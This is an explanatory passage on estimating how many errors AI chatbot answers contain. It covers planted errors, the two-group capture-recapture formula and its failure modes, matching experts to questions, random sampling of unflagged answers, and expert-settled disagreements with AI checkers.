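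Researchers can make planted errors more realistic by copying the ways models actually fail. Huang and colleagues studied real errors in AI research reports, then altered genuine sentences in similar ways, for example by citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. A pharmacist could plant an omission by deleting the warning about simvastatin from a good answer about clarithromycin. But researchers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about. They also need to keep planted errors out of ordinary chatbot use, where somebody might follow the advice.

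### Estimating missed errors with two groups

Two groups can review the same answers independently, which avoids the need to plant anything. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the first group finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* errors are on both lists, the estimated total is:

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The second group found *m* of the first group's *n*₁ errors, so its catch rate is *m*/*n*₁. Dividing the total number of errors it found by that rate gives the formula. A larger overlap suggests that fewer errors remain to be found.

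The method fails when some errors are invisible to both groups. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors, and laypeople can recognize only 40 of them. Two groups of laypeople each find 20 of those 40, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 20/10 = 40 errors. Together the groups have found 30, so it seems that only 10 remain, when 70 do. Larger groups would find more of the 40 visible errors, but the estimate would stay at about 40 and look more certain.

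Replacing one of the lay groups with experts can fix this. Suppose the experts find half of the 100 errors and are equally likely to find an error whether or not laypeople can see it. Their 50 errors will then include about 10 of the 20 that the lay group found, so the estimate is 20 × 50/10 = 100, which is correct.

Errors that laypeople can see are probably easier for experts to find too. If the experts catch 70 per cent of the 40 visible errors and 30 per cent of the other 60, they find 46, including 14 that the laypeople also found. The estimate is then 20 × 46/14, or about 66, which is closer to the true total of 100 but still too low. Groups that look for different things make the estimate too high. If pharmacists and lawyers each find 20 errors but have only 2 in common, the formula gives 200, whatever the true total.

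### A better public exercise

The public challenges at DEF CON, a hacker conference, drew their participants from whoever attended. Organizers who want to find plausible errors could instead recruit people by field and give them questions whose answers they can judge. The relevant knowledge can also come from everyday experience, such as using a wheelchair.

Huang and colleagues did something similar with specialists rather than the general public. The specialists had PhD-level knowledge in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and each specialist chose the three they felt most confident judging and checked 40 claims from each report. A quarter of all the items they checked were hidden test claims with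 known answers, and the specialists knew that their full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

Even so, they judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly. Four out of five claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80 per cent. The result implies that the specialists caught between 51 and 76 per cent of the false claims, depending on how many true ones they accepted. At those rates, experts who reported 100 errors would have missed roughly 30 to 95 more. Matching experts to questions is therefore not enough to make their grades reliable, at least for long research reports.

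Organizers also need to record who was able to judge each answer. Suppose 1,000 people read the simvastatin answer, but only ten know enough about drug interactions to judge it, and two of those ten flag it. A fifth of the competent readers have then flagged the answer, which is a good reason to ask a pharmacist, but counting all 1,000 readers would make approval look almost unanimous. A "cannot judge" button would help to identify the competent readers, but some people would overestimate their knowledge, so testing it beforehand would be more reliable.

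Finally, experts should grade a random sample of the answers that nobody flagged. In a hypothetical exercise that produces 100,000 answers, participants flag 500, and experts confirm that 100 of those are wrong. The experts then grade 300 of the other 99,500, chosen at random, and find errors in 12, or 4 per cent. At that rate, about 3,980 of the unflagged answers would be wrong, with a plausible range from 2,300 to 6,900. The participants would have flagged only about 2.5 per cent of all the wrong answers.

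The BBC and EBU study had journalists grade every answer to its shared questions, so it also did not rely on users to flag errors. OpenAI mostly publishes error rates for conversations in which errors are especially likely, including those that users flagged, and warns that these rates do not represent ordinary use. A random sample of ordinary conversations would show how common errors are.

Random sampling often misses rare errors. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake about medicines, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including one. Organizers can take more of the sample from subjects where mistakes do the most harm, if they adjust for this when estimating the overall error rate. Huang and colleagues also concentrated on important and risky claims, because their specialists could not check everything.

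### Are there enough experts?

Whether experts have enough time depends on what they have to check. A pharmacist who spent ten minutes checking each of 300 short answers would need 50 hours, which any large developer could pay for. Research reports are much harder to check. According to Huang and colleagues, checking a single claim can take hours, and one report may contain hundreds. They also consider it unrealistic to have several experts check each claim, because expertise is so specialized.

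Their solution is to have experts settle disagreements instead of checking every claim from scratch. An AI checker compares its verdicts with the existing labels. Where they differ, it gives its evidence, and an expert decides which case is stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent. Some of that gain may come from looking at the same claims more than once. If the checker and the original expert both miss an error, there is no disagreement to settle and the error stays hidden.

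It is less clear how closely an expert's field has to match the question. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that doctors agreed more when grading within their own specialty. But they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Doctors in different specialties also share much medical knowledge, so this result gives little reason to let them grade answers in other fields, such as law.

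Experts in the same field can share a mistake, just as laypeople can. When bromide was a common medicine, a panel of doctors might well have approved an answer that recommended it. A second panel would probably have agreed, and the two-group formula would have given a count of zero errors. Finding the mistake would have required evidence of what happened to patients.
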